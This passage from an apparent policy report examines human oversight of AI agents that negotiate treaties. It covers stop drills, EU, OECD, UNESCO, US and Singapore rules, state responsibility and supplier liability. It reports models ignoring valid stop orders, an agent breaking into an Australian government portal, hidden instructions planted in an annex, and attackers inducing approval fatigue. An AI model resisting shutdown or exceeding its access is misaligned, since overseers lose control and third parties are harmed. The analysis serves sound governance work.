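The ministry would be wrong to report a stopping time of 40 seconds. On Friday, the official on duty may not have known where the control was. On Wednesday, one sub-agent was missing from the ministry's list and kept sending messages until a technician found it. Some drills should start with an ambiguous alert instead of an order, to measure how long people take to decide. Others should send the model no stop order, to test whether the procedure works without its cooperation.

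Suppose the ministry fixes these faults and then completes 30 drills without a failure. If the procedure really failed one time in ten, a clean run of 30 would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). At the usual 95% confidence level, the drills rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean drills, which gives 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the ministry would see a clean run more than one time in five.

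Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. No delegation can assemble its staff that often, but a program can test the mail block, the credentials and the sub-agents every night and reach 300 in under a year. The handover to a human will never get that many trials, so the ministry should expect it to fail occasionally and keep a second person briefed. Nightly tests are evidence only for the conditions they cover, so the count should start again whenever the ministry changes the model or the mail system.

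## What existing rules and principles require

Most of the precautions described so far are voluntary. As of early December 2026, no known law, standard or set of principles had a rule specifically for AI that negotiates or drafts agreements for a state. The strictest binding rules on human oversight cover other uses of AI, such as hiring and border control, and several exempt national security. The guidance that best fits a negotiating agent is recent and non-binding.

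### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed law on the subject. It places most duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and fewer on deployers, which use them. A foreign ministry in an EU country would normally be a deployer, but would also be a provider if it built its own system.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

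- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

In the cod talks, these powers would let an official correct a draft, reject it or halt the agent. Reversing an offer is harder once the agent has sent it. Article 14 also lets people intervene but doesn't generally require them to approve anything, so a compliant agent could send offers that an official monitors but never approves.

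The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A treaty text also needs two independent readers, but the Act doesn't require them. The Act requires automatic logs and prior testing for every high-risk system, and deployers must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

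All of this applies only to high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws already regulate. The rest appear in *Annex III*, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. No entry mentions diplomacy, treaties or negotiation between states. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so a regulator can't add treaty drafting by analogy. The guidelines are not binding, but the wording of the annex is hard to read any other way.

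Annex III classifies systems by their purpose, regardless of how autonomous they are. Software that drafts decisions in small-claims cases to assist a court, an example on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, is therefore high-risk, but an agent that offers another country 12,000 tonnes of cod without human approval is not. A provider also cannot take a system off the list just by adding a human reviewer. The Act's high-risk rules mainly address harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bad fishing quota could close a port, but it harms individuals only indirectly.

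A few features could still put a negotiating system on the list. Emotion recognition is in Annex III, so a tool that inferred from a diplomat's face or voice whether she was about to concede would probably be high-risk. Putting that tool in a separate module wouldn't change this, because the European Commission would assess linked components together if they jointly served a high-risk purpose. A tool that helped an arbitration panel apply the law to a disputed sea boundary might also be high-risk, since the entry on justice covers some dispute resolution. The delegations' own tools probably would not be, because the draft guidelines exclude tools for the parties to a court case and their lawyers.

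An AI system that monitored how well a ministry's lawyers checked drafts could be high-risk under the employment heading, even though the system that wrote the drafts was not.

A ministry may also get Article 14's features by accident. If a provider markets an office agent for almost any purpose and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as intended for those uses too. The delegation would then receive a system with a stop function designed for, say, benefit claims. The stop function would be useful, but the ministry would still need to test whether it works during an exchange of offers.

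Article 50 imposes a lighter duty that applies even to systems not on the high-risk list. Providers must design systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that wrote to the neighbour's diplomats would therefore need to carry a notice. Players in the chip-trading experiment, by contrast, could not tell who was using AI. In principle the Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign government.

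The other duty concerns training. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty, and providers and deployers now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Even these duties do not apply if the system falls under the national-security exclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the wording, which excludes systems for use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor can benefit as well as a ministry. A system that only drafts arms-control texts for a defence ministry would probably fall outside the Act, but one that also drafts fisheries agreements would not, because its use would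 not be exclusively for those purposes. Even if a fisheries mandate is secret, that alone probably does not make it a national-security matter.

Talks about sanctions, ports or undersea cables are harder to classify. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice, and that other laws may narrow the exclusion. A ministry could avoid having to classify such talks by using the same oversight procedure whether or not the exclusion applies.

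The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. Older systems have more time. The European Commission's draft, which predates the final Omnibus, gives those intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030.

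### The Council of Europe, the OECD and UNESCO

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five states, including at least three Council members, have done so.

The convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, rather than a list of specific uses. States must apply it to their own public authorities. A system that drafted an extradition treaty could plausibly be covered because the text would affect people's liberty, but one that drafted a cod quota probably would not be.

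Its Article 8 requires states to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks, but does not mention approval or a stop function. Article 16 is more specific, requiring documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

Article 3 lets a state exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and it excludes national defence altogether. The security exception is wider than the EU's, because the activity need not serve security exclusively. A government could describe many treaties as protecting its security interests. It would still have to respect its own democratic institutions and international law, including its human rights obligations.

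The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles as a recommendation in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover everyone who plays an active part in developing or operating AI, including a ministry with a negotiating system. The OECD recommends a capacity for human oversight, records that make decisions traceable, and ways, as appropriate, to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves undesirably. The cod agent fits that description after its mistaken offer, but the principles do not specify who may give the order or how quickly the system must stop.

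UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, comes closest to a rule for treaties. Under it, "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Consenting to a treaty is usually such a decision, and sending an offer arguably is too. The recommendation also accepts that people may choose to hand over control in limited contexts, as ministers would by approving a range for monthly quota changes. However, UNESCO cannot enforce the recommendation, and the text does not specify how difficult to reverse a decision must be.

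### American and Canadian rules for their own officials

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies, including the State Department. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on certain interests. Most of these, such as civil rights and access to public services, concern individuals, but they also include critical infrastructure and strategic assets or resources.

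A fish stock or the minerals in a trade agreement might count as a strategic resource. The memorandum does not mention negotiation, so the agency would have to decide whether the label applies, and it has little incentive to apply it because that would bring more work. The agency could also argue that the head of delegation treats the AI's draft as one input among several, so the draft is not a "principal basis" for her offer. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that argument when she has one night to read the draft.

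If the use is high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

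The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems under permanent protection for information classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. A system that held the secret 10,000-tonne ceiling on a classified network would probably qualify. Keeping an American mandate secret can therefore also exempt the software from these rules. This is less likely under the EU Act because its exclusion depends on the system's purpose.

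Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about clients, broadly the people and businesses the government serves. The directive doesn't cover treaty talks, because another state is not a client. It might apply to a system that assessed suppliers for a public contract, depending on the decision.

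The directive's method would nonetheless suit a foreign ministry. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, partly according to how easily the effects could be reversed. A human must make the final decision at level III, where effects are difficult to reverse, and at level IV, where they are irreversible. A ministry that adapted the questionnaire could put a search of old cod agreements at level I and the acceptance of a treaty text at level IV.

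### Guidance for AI agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and data, make particular people accountable, test the agent and monitor it afterwards.

IMDA also calls for human approval at significant checkpoints. The second edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists IMDA's four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. All four apply to the cod talks. Accepting a text is a high-stakes decision, and sending an offer is irreversible. Three concessions in a row with nothing in return would be unusual, and the 10,000-tonne ceiling is a limit set by the user. An agent that followed this advice could search old agreements freely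 but would need approval before sending any offer.

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a conference in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It is a scientific document with no legal force. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The first, "least privilege", is that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task.

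Principle 10 calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. Between those points, a person can watch the agent, review its actions in batches or use another AI system to help check them. The organisation can relax its approval requirements as the agent proves reliable.

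Principle 8 requires that people be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the controls. The report favours graded responses over a single off switch. For instance, a delegation could hold all outgoing mail while the agent finished comparing clauses. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 similarly calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems.

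Under Principle 8, whoever controls the agent's computing environment is also responsible for undoing its effects there. That works for a damaged file on the ministry's server, but the delegation does not control the neighbour's inbox. Bengio and colleagues also limit the companion report to agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised. The report leaves out agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goal, which would include one that accepts any terms to close a deal.

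Governments have only begun to write their own advice on AI agents. In September 2026 the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* introduced a new working group. Its members, who work in governments around the world, agree that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. They write that a person using an agent sets the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. A minister does much the same with a negotiating mandate, but the group's opening examples are benefits, licences, emergency services and justice rather than negotiation. The article gives only its authors' views and imposes no duties on any government.

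A developer can also try to train suitable behaviour into the model. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), applies to the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

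That last rule would suit a delegation. If nobody had approved a herring offer of 54% by the deadline, the agent would let the deadline pass. But as of September 2026, Microsoft had not used the draft in training, and it planned to revise the text before using it to guide development from 2027. A ministry would also need its own tests, since some models have not followed stop orders even after confirming that they were genuine.

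### Do stop and rollback duties fit agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is difficult to achieve with agents. An emergency switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to foresee those events. An agent working alone in new situations may cause harm in a way nobody foresaw. Their example of unpredictable failure is a Claude agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

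Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. The person in charge also has to understand what the agent is doing as it happens, but agents can act faster than people can follow.

The argument about foreseeing events applies more to automatic switches than to manual ones. An official can block the agent's outgoing mail over a problem she didn't predict, if she notices it in time. The argument about rollback is harder to answer in diplomacy, because even a withdrawn offer has revealed something to the other side.

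Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the provider must build oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but that the deployer has no clear duty to put those measures into practice. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. On their reading, a ministry could buy a system with a good approval screen and never switch the screen on.

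This may be too pessimistic. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests the legislators expected deployers to implement those measures. A court may have to settle the question after the rules begin to apply.

The best reply to the objection about rollback is Principle 10's proposal to base approval on whether an action can be undone. A person approves irreversible actions beforehand, while the agent takes reversible ones without waiting and a person checks them later. Rollback is then needed only where it might work. Article 14 allows this, since it requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context.

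Graded approval still depends on people reading what they approve. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many requests begin to accept them without scrutiny. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause such fatigue deliberately. In the cod talks, the neighbour could do this by raising twenty trivial points before the one that mattered. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use provide some contrary evidence. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, so their oversight seems to have changed form rather than disappeared.

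A foreign ministry would also struggle to gather enough evidence to relax approval requirements. A delegation may send only 30 offers in a season, whereas a coding agent can complete thousands of tasks. As with halt drills, 30 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. Small quota adjustments would build a record only slightly faster. Monthly adjustments for five fish stocks would produce 60 results a year, so it would take five years to get the roughly 300 clean results needed to show a failure rate below 1%. Even then, a good record on small adjustments would be weak evidence of how the system would handle a rare, large concession.

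### The frameworks compared

The table compares what each framework asks for when it applies. "Limit authority" means restricting in advance what the system can do or reach.

| Framework | Limit authority | Approve | Stop | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No specific duty | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes | Yes, with automatic logs | Yes |
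| Council of Europe convention | No specific duty | General oversight only | No specific duty | Yes | Where appropriate |
| OECD Principles | No specific duty | General oversight only | Yes, as appropriate | Yes | Risk management, with no specific test |
| UNESCO Recommendation | In general terms | Yes, if the effects are difficult to reverse | No specific duty | Yes | Yes, if human rights are at risk |
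| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | No specific duty | Oversight suited to the use | Fail-safe where practicable | Yes, through an impact assessment | Yes |
| Canada's directive | No specific duty | Yes, at levels III and IV | Backup plans at levels III and IV | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore's agent framework | Yes | Yes, at four triggers | Yes, in an IMDA case study | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, through least privilege | Yes, by risk and reversibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

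Only the last two rows cover all five duties, and both describe voluntary guidance from 2026. For this purpose, the binding texts are weakest in the first column. A mandate is above all a limit on authority, and none of these texts specifically requires a ministry to build that limit into its software.

None of the frameworks specifically addresses negotiation for a state. The OECD and UNESCO texts are broad enough to include it, and Singapore's guidance applies by analogy, but none of the three covers secret reservation values or offers that another government can accept. Recent American and Chinese statements about human control concern military decisions.

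A ministry can make the missing duties binding on itself and its supplier. Its purchase contract can require the functions in Article 14, logs that its staff can read, and a test before delivery. A ministerial order can list the actions that need approval and name the people who may give it. Two governments can also agree on duties before talks open, for example that neither will send an offer without an official's approval.

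## Who answers when the system gets it wrong

When an agreement that an AI system helped to make turns out badly, the neighbouring government may demand compensation, parliament may ask which official was at fault, the ministry may want its money back from the supplier, and the public may want to know what happened. People call all of this "accountability", but different rules govern each demand. For example, a state can owe another state compensation even if none of its officials did anything blameworthy, and an official can lose her job over a mistake that broke no law.

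### Responsibility to other states

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out when one state must answer to another for breaking international law. Governments and courts widely accept its articles as a statement of customary law, though the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own.

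Most errors in the cod and herring talks would not breach any obligation. No rule forbids a government to offer 12,000 tonnes when its minister wanted to offer less, or to sign a treaty without a useful clause. It would be a breach if, for example, an agent broke into the neighbour's document server to find out the neighbour's reservation value. That could happen, since an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026. A more ordinary breach would occur if a system that adjusts a treaty quota each month licensed 3,000 tonnes more than the treaty allows.

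Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state. The Commission's commentary, which the African human rights institute IHRDA quotes in its case-law database, extends this to organs of any kind and at any level, including local government, so a fisheries ministry qualifies. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that issues fishing permits. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as a consultant the delegation hires to run its agent.

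Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct remains the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The ministry therefore could not defend itself by showing that it had told its agent, in the prompt, to stay out of other people's computers. In treaty-making, by contrast, an unauthorised person's act normally has no legal effect. A single unauthorised email could therefore fail to commit the government to a deal but still make it responsible for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential.

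Domestic law often makes principals less liable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's summary that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Article 7 is also limited because it mentions organs and empowered bodies but not the people covered by Article 8. If the consultant's agent ignored its instructions, the neighbour would find it harder to attribute the break-in to the state.

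Lawyers disagree about whether the articles apply to software. The Commission's commentary says that every act of a state must include an action or omission by a person or group, and some scholars conclude that an AI agent cannot act for a state under current law. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that this requires only some human involvement, which the people who deploy, configure and prompt an agent normally provide. It also argues that an agent's conduct can count as the state's even if the agent has no legal personality. This may be because the agent depends completely on the state's computers, or because the state has effective control through its ability to direct the agent and shut it down.

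A court might not need to settle this for a ministry's own system, because the ministry's staff chose the software, gave it a mail account and left it running, and Article 4 attributes their conduct to the state. This too is an inference, and it weakens as people do less. *Treaty-Following AI* warns of a gap in responsibility if a highly autonomous agent has no legal status of its own and no recognised link to a state.

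*Treaty-Following AI* points out that a state controls a militia by threatening to withdraw support, whereas it can halt software directly. But some models have continued operating after a valid stop order. If responsibility depends on effective control, a government that neglected its halt procedure could benefit from its own carelessness by arguing that it had no such control. Attributing the system's conduct to the state through the ministry's staff avoids that result.

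A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation. For 3,000 tonnes of excess cod, it could give up the same amount next year or pay for the fish, including the neighbour's lost profits. Under Article 32, it cannot use its own law as an excuse for not paying. Article 23 excuses a breach if an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made performance impossible, but not if the state helped cause the event or had accepted the risk. A ministry that knew its software made errors would struggle to meet that test.

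Under Article 39, the home government can owe less if the neighbour wilfully or negligently contributed to its own injury. This might apply if the neighbour had hidden instructions in an annex and the agent followed them. The home government would need the annex and the agent's log to prove it.

A private company's agent is usually the company's responsibility. But states have a duty, known as due diligence, to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under their control from seriously harming other states. A government could breach that duty by ignoring repeated warnings about a domestic company's agents, even if it had never used the agents itself.

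### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* also proposes a way to prevent some wrongful acts. AI agents would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the government had designated. Two states would agree on the treaty's text, and each would then deploy only agents that check their planned actions against it. Suppose the cod treaty limits the home fleet to 40,000 tonnes, and a minister tells the licensing agent to issue permits for 2,000 more. The agent would refuse because the permits would exceed the treaty limit.

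AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and a treaty could serve as another such text. The agent could follow it without respecting the law or fearing punishment. The neighbour would gain a promise that is harder to break, because it would no longer depend only on the minister's good faith. Agents can also process very long documents, so the states could write detailed rules for individual ports or boats.

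Attribution matters for technical as well as legal reasons. A sophisticated agent might reason that it may issue the permits because the treaty binds only states and the agent is neither a state nor part of one. The states could close this loophole with a clause that names the agents covered and attributes their conduct to the state that deploys them. Making the agents legal persons would have the opposite effect, because a breach could then be attributed to the agent instead of the state.

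The plan also depends on the agent reading the treaty fairly. A model trained to please its users may favour its own government's interpretation, and its written reasoning may not show how it reached the answer. Each government would need proof that the other was running the agreed model with the agreed text. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that current agents are probably too unreliable for this and presents the idea as preparation for better ones.

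An agent's power to refuse also conflicts with human override. If the home government's officials can overrule a refusal, the neighbour gains little assurance, but if they can't, an agent that misreads the treaty could block lawful permits. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that final authority over interpretation should remain with suitable, independent people. For example, the two governments could appoint a joint panel to hear urgent appeals, so that an official could challenge a refusal but not cancel it herself.

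Although the proposal is not about negotiation, a delegation could use the method to block an offer that would violate an existing agreement, such as an offer to give the neighbour fish already promised to a third country. The method would not catch a poor bargain or a missing clause, because neither breaches a treaty.

### Which official answers at home

In a hypothetical case, an old herring treaty has a safeguard clause that lets either government close its waters to the other's boats if the stock collapses. The deputy head of one government's delegation tells the AI system to cut the new draft from forty pages to thirty, and the system removes the clause. A reviewer approves the draft, the minister signs it and parliament agrees to ratification. Two years later the stock collapses, and that government has no right to keep the neighbour's boats out.

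The reviewer says she had one evening for the review and did not know that the system deleted clauses. The minister says he relied on her approval. The system owner, the official who runs the software, says treaty content is the lawyers' responsibility. The supplier says it told customers in its terms of use to check all output.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in roughly such cases. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict, so it seems unfair to blame either. *Operational Agency* (2026), which summarises his argument, adds that an AI system's independence can hide the human choices behind what it does.

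The ministry could have predicted that a model told to cut ten pages would sometimes cut something important, because tests had already shown models damaging documents they edited. It did not need to foresee that the system would delete this particular clause. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes is responsible for a crash even if it could not have predicted where the crash would happen. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower in drafting than Matthias's argument first suggests. It would be wider if two negotiating agents developed a tactic that nobody had seen before.

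The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where misplaced blame falls on the human nearest an automated system and protects the system and the organisations behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

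The herring reviewer is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval, so investigators could easily hold her responsible and never ask who gave her one evening to read thirty pages. She did miss the clause, but disciplining her would leave the deadline and the software unchanged for the next reviewer.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for that outcome. Having someone merely press "approve" doesn't satisfy either condition.

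The system in the herring case responded to the instruction to save ten pages but not to the reason for the safeguard clause. Tracing also fails. The reviewer knew she was responsible for the text but did not know that the software deleted clauses. The system owner knew about the deletions but did not think he was responsible for treaties. Human control was not meaningful on this account, even though a human had approved every page. The fix is to make one person responsible for the text and ensure that person knows what the software deletes.

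Another view is that the supposed gap is just a failure to assign duties. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone answers for autonomous machines depends on human choices, not on how complex the machines become. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The law settled who answers for these cars even though it did not make them more predictable.

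Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated calculation rather than AI, supports this view. From 2015 the government used it to send unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. In 2023 a royal commission traced the failure largely to ministers and senior officials. They could understand the calculation and stop it, so the responsibility gap Matthias describes did not arise.

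Pérez-Hernández wants the same clarity in diplomacy. Diplomats put their names on the cables they send, he writes, and institutions must state who is responsible when AI-assisted analysis is wrong. For the herring treaty, the ministry could have assigned these duties before drafting began:

| Person | Excuse | Duty that would remove the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Too little time, and no warning about deletions | Compare the draft with the old treaty and the mandate, and refuse approval if there is too little time |
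| Minister | Relied on the reviewer | Read a list of removed clauses before signing, and allow enough time for review |
| System owner | Treaty content is for lawyers | Test the software on treaty texts and tell reviewers in writing how it fails |
| Supplier | Told customers to check | Report known faults, and every change to the model before the ministry uses it |

Duties help only if people have the power to carry them out. Making the reviewer responsible without letting her delay the signature would create another crumple zone, where she takes the blame for errors she couldn't stop. The British rule on self-driving cars is fairer because it puts responsibility on the manufacturer, which can change the software, rather than on the passenger.

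Some errors would remain even if everyone did their duty, since two careful readers can both miss an omitted clause. Matthias is right that there may be nobody to fairly blame in such a case, but somebody would still have to explain the error to parliament and try to repair it. The ministry can decide in advance who that is. It should be whoever decided to use the system knowing how often reviewers miss errors. For a treaty, this will usually be the minister.

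### What the supplier owes and what it controls

Suing the supplier may not be an easier way to recover the loss. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, an analysis for the law and policy site Just Security, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems. By contrast, Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts liability law less than most people assume.

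The disagreement matters in practice in the United States, where the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Responsibility may also be split among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Under strict liability, the ministry in the herring case would not have to prove that the supplier was careless, but it would still have to show that the software caused the loss. The supplier would reply that the ministry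 had ordered the cuts and approved the result.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). They can still dispute what caused the loss and how much of it was their fault. EU member states must apply new product liability rules from 9 December 2026. These rules cover software, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so a ministry could not use them to recover the value of a lost clause.

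The purchase contract will therefore matter most, and software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. If the ministry pays €300,000 a year and the missing clause costs €5 million, such a cap would limit recovery to 6% of the loss. The supplier would charge more for a much higher cap and would argue that it cannot insure against the consequences of a treaty.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a proposal by Noam Kolt, the legal scholar who wrote *Governing AI Agents*, to divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The supplier is best placed to prevent faults in the model, and the ministry is best placed to prevent careless prompts. A ministry could therefore write a contract that makes the supplier liable for leaks and unannounced model changes, while accepting the risk of its own instructions. Access to logs and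 help with an investigation may be more useful to the ministry than a higher cap on the supplier's liability.

The supplier may also be able to change, restrict or withdraw the model, a power that damages do not address. That power became an issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

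On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

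The case concerned military use, and neither court decided who is liable for a bad draft, but a foreign ministry faces the same trade-off. If the supplier can update the model at any time, it can fix faults quickly and has a weaker excuse for not fixing them, but it could also alter the system during talks. If the ministry runs a fixed version on its own computers, the supplier has less influence, and the ministry must take more responsibility for faults it could have found.

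A supplier may even have an interest in the agreement. An AI company would care about the wording of a treaty on data flows or computer chips, and a small, consistent bias in the drafts would be hard to notice. For such talks, a ministry could check the text with a second supplier's model, use its own servers to run the gate that enforces its limits, and have a human draft the clauses that affect the supplier.

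### What the public can find out

Pozniak and Sania point out that governments using AI in diplomacy conceal the tasks, data and models involved, while suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose failures. The most consequential uses may therefore be the least visible. Failures are also hard to identify from results, because a diplomatic decision can take years to show its effects, and other events influence those effects too.

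Pozniak and Sania recommend checking the process instead, and suggest secure access for outside examiners, redacted system descriptions and tests on invented scenarios. For instance, a national auditor with security clearance could check whether a human had approved every offer that required approval, and publish the number of failures without revealing any figure from the mandate.

Reports of failures can also arrive too late to be useful. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian portal did so on 19 June 2026. It reached both public and non-public files in a system that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from official emails and text messages, which shows where the delay arose:

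| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Until the prime minister told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 97 days. It found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs, then emailed a warning at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness.

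Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable. He described the impact as "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that a taskforce would examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether existing laws were adequate.

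Services Australia has been slow to report breaches as well. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it had notified the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 data breaches at least 50 days after learning of them. These were other incidents, and as far as anyone has reported, AI agents did not cause most of them. But the delays suggest that a duty to report is not enough if nobody enforces a deadline.

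A similar delay could ruin a negotiation. If a delegation's agent had leaked its secret ceiling on 19 June and the governments had signed in August, a warning in September would have been useless. The contract should require the supplier to telephone a named duty officer within a day of any suspected leak, even if it has not finished investigating. The ministry should test that number during its halt drills.

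Much of the Australian timeline became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. The minister for government services released almost 100 pages in November. Parliament could obtain this record because it existed and contained few diplomatic secrets. A request for the prompts behind a fishing treaty would meet more resistance, since the two governments may be negotiating again within months.

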